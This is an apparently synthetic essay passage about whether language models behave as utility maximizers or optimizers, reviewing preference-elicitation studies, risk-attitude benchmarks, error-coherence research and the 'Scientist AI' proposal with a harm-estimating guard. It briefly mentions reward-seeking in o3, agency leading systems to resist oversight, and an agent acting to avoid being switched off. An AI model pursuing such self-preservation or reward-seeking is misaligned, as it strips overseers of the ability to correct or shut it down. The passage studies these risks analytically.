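*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models for the maximizer's defining property. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, required an answer of "A" or "B", and repeated the questions with the options swapped.

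Because answers vary, they gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and fitted these numbers to the choices:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ has an average of 1, $y$ has an average of 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time.

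The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circular preference, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models also assigned lotteries values closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as the expected-utility rule requires.

These results support calling large models as-if maximizers on this questionnaire, but give little support for using the term more broadly. In a more direct test, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and checked whether the model named the option with its highest fitted utility. The largest models did so just over 60% of the time, whereas a strict maximizer would always do so.

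The most striking results were "exchange rates", which the researchers calculated instead of asking the model for them. They fitted a curve $U(N) = a\ln N + b$ for each country, where $N$ is the number of lives, and found where the curves were equal. According to the fit, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

Such a calculation can produce a large ratio from a slight preference. Suppose a model picks one Japanese life over one American life 55% of the time, which is a utility difference of about 0.18 if each utility has a spread of 1. If the model also values ten American lives only 0.18 more than one, the exchange rate is ten American lives to one Japanese life. The ratio alone is therefore weak evidence of how strong the preference is, though this example does not show that GPT-4o's figure arose in this way.

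Forced choices also can't properly test whether a model's preferences are complete, because a model that can answer only "A" or "B" can't report that it has no preference. Completeness was what Thornley and his opponents were arguing about in the coherence debate. Mazeika and colleagues took greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model might become more decisive just by getting better at answering multiple-choice questions. "Randomness, Not Representation" (2025), by Ariba Khan and colleagues, raised a broader doubt by finding that the preferences models state in surveys change a lot with the format of the question.

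Results changed again with newer models. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, worth 10 on average, and a sure amount between 5 and 15. GPT-4.1 switched to the sure amount at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5. Since the sure amounts were whole numbers, one would expect 9.5 from a model that chooses the gamble over 9 tokens but takes a sure 10.

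This is also relevant to the word "maximizer", but the pattern did not hold everywhere. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral towards risk when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less in exchange for certainty. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.1 tokens when choosing for itself and at 8.0 when choosing for a person. A utility function could fit both results if extra millions matter less and it matters who gets the tokens. Opus 5's switching point also moved by almost a full token depending on which option came first, which is harder to fit. The order made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

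Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models give more consistent answers because they calculate the expected value, which doesn't depend on how the question is worded. But they also found that when a bad result would close a bridge, for example, some models refused the gamble under every wording, even though it was worth more on average. A system that follows any single clear rule is consistent, like Shah's agent that always picks the action starting with "A". Mikaelson and colleagues do not claim that the models have coherent utilities, or that the models' answers about lotteries predict how they will act as agents.

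### Wrong goals or random mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at failures instead of preferences. Their study bears on "optimizer" in the steering sense. If a system steers reliably towards the wrong target, its errors should be similar each time. If it is a "hot mess", they should differ. The authors split the error accordingly:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

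Suppose the right answer is 10. A system that always answers 14 has the same average squared error, 16, as a system that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. The first system's error is all squared bias, so its incoherence is 0, while the second's is all variance, so its incoherence is 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This held even when they compared long and short attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

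In another experiment, they trained networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, then let each network continue from its own predictions. They found that bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger, and concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

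But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a system's answers vary less. If a small model has a squared bias of 50 and a variance of 50, its incoherence is 0.5. A larger model with a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 15 has an incoherence of 0.75, although its answers vary much less. The tasks also had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve. The reward-seeking in late versions of o3 may be an example, because it made some failures quite consistent.

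They also argue that language models are "dynamical systems, but not optimizers" before reinforcement learning, and that almost no dynamical system optimizes a fixed objective. This argument has the same weakness as Turner's theorems about power, which is that developers don't pick systems at random. Almost no random system plays good chess either, but developers can build ones that do. The argument is useful for pointing out that making a system behave consistently takes work. Averaging many answers reduces the variance, but an agent that has already sent an email can't average it with the emails it might have sent.

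### Capable systems without agency

If agency comes in degrees, developers might choose to build AI with less of it. MacDermott and colleagues note that Dennett in 2017 and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, in 2023 had called for AI that is deliberately not agentic. "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, develops this idea into a proposal for a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. People could use it for research, including on AI safety.

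The Scientist AI resembles Karnofsky's tool AI, but with more emphasis on honest uncertainty and less on displaying plans. Bengio and colleagues also answer the objection that people will build agents anyway. They suggest that a Scientist AI could estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, so that a program can block actions that are too risky.

One objection, which also applies to Karnofsky's tools, is that a short program can turn a question-answerer into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. A non-agentic network can therefore be part of an agentic system, so the proposal needs rules about who may connect the network to what.

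Predictions can also affect what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts a run on a bank, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast true. A system trained only for accuracy could come to favour such self-fulfilling forecasts, unless its designers have it answer as if nobody will read them. A system that learns to predict may also contain a planner with a goal of its own. Cohen and Hutter disagreed with earlier writers about this.

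If the guard allows any action with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, an agent that takes 10,000 such actions could still cause almost ten harmful events on average. The threshold therefore has to account for the number of actions the agents take, which is large for agents in the product sense.

### Where the words still merge

The older usage continued alongside this work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, uses "agency" to mean persistent steering towards a target, much like Soares's behavioural sense of "wanting". A picture in the same section shows AlphaZero's search tree, with a caption that describes the program as the archetype of a "consequentialist agent maximizing a utility function".

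The caption is a fair description of how AlphaZero plays, since the program scores positions by its estimated chance of winning. But the section is about dangerous capabilities, and it later says that agency may lead systems to preserve themselves and resist oversight. AlphaZero can do neither because it searches only over moves in a game, so the picture illustrates a search and a utility function but not the danger.

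Hägele and colleagues also use "optimizer" in more than one sense. Their introduction discusses systems that coherently pursue a wrong objective in the world, while their experiment with the bowl-shaped function trains networks to copy the steps of a numerical algorithm. They describe this as trying to train a model to implement a mesa-optimizer. But a network could learn to copy those steps without doing any search of its own, and it has no environment to act on.

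Critics of the risk argument also merge the words. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, writes of "AI agents optimizing a utility function" and argues that language models have no goals of their own, only those in users' prompts. He also argues that no real system could evaluate every outcome. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences. He concludes that a realistic utility function cannot be computed and that this rules out instrumental convergence.

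The calculation is a good argument against a perfect maximizer, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already called intractable in 2016. It doesn't rule out an agent that looks a few steps ahead, sees that someone will switch it off before it finishes, and acts to prevent that. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human while examining a tiny fraction of those sequences. Heylighen's conclusion about instrumental goals would follow only if an agent had to be a perfect maximizer.
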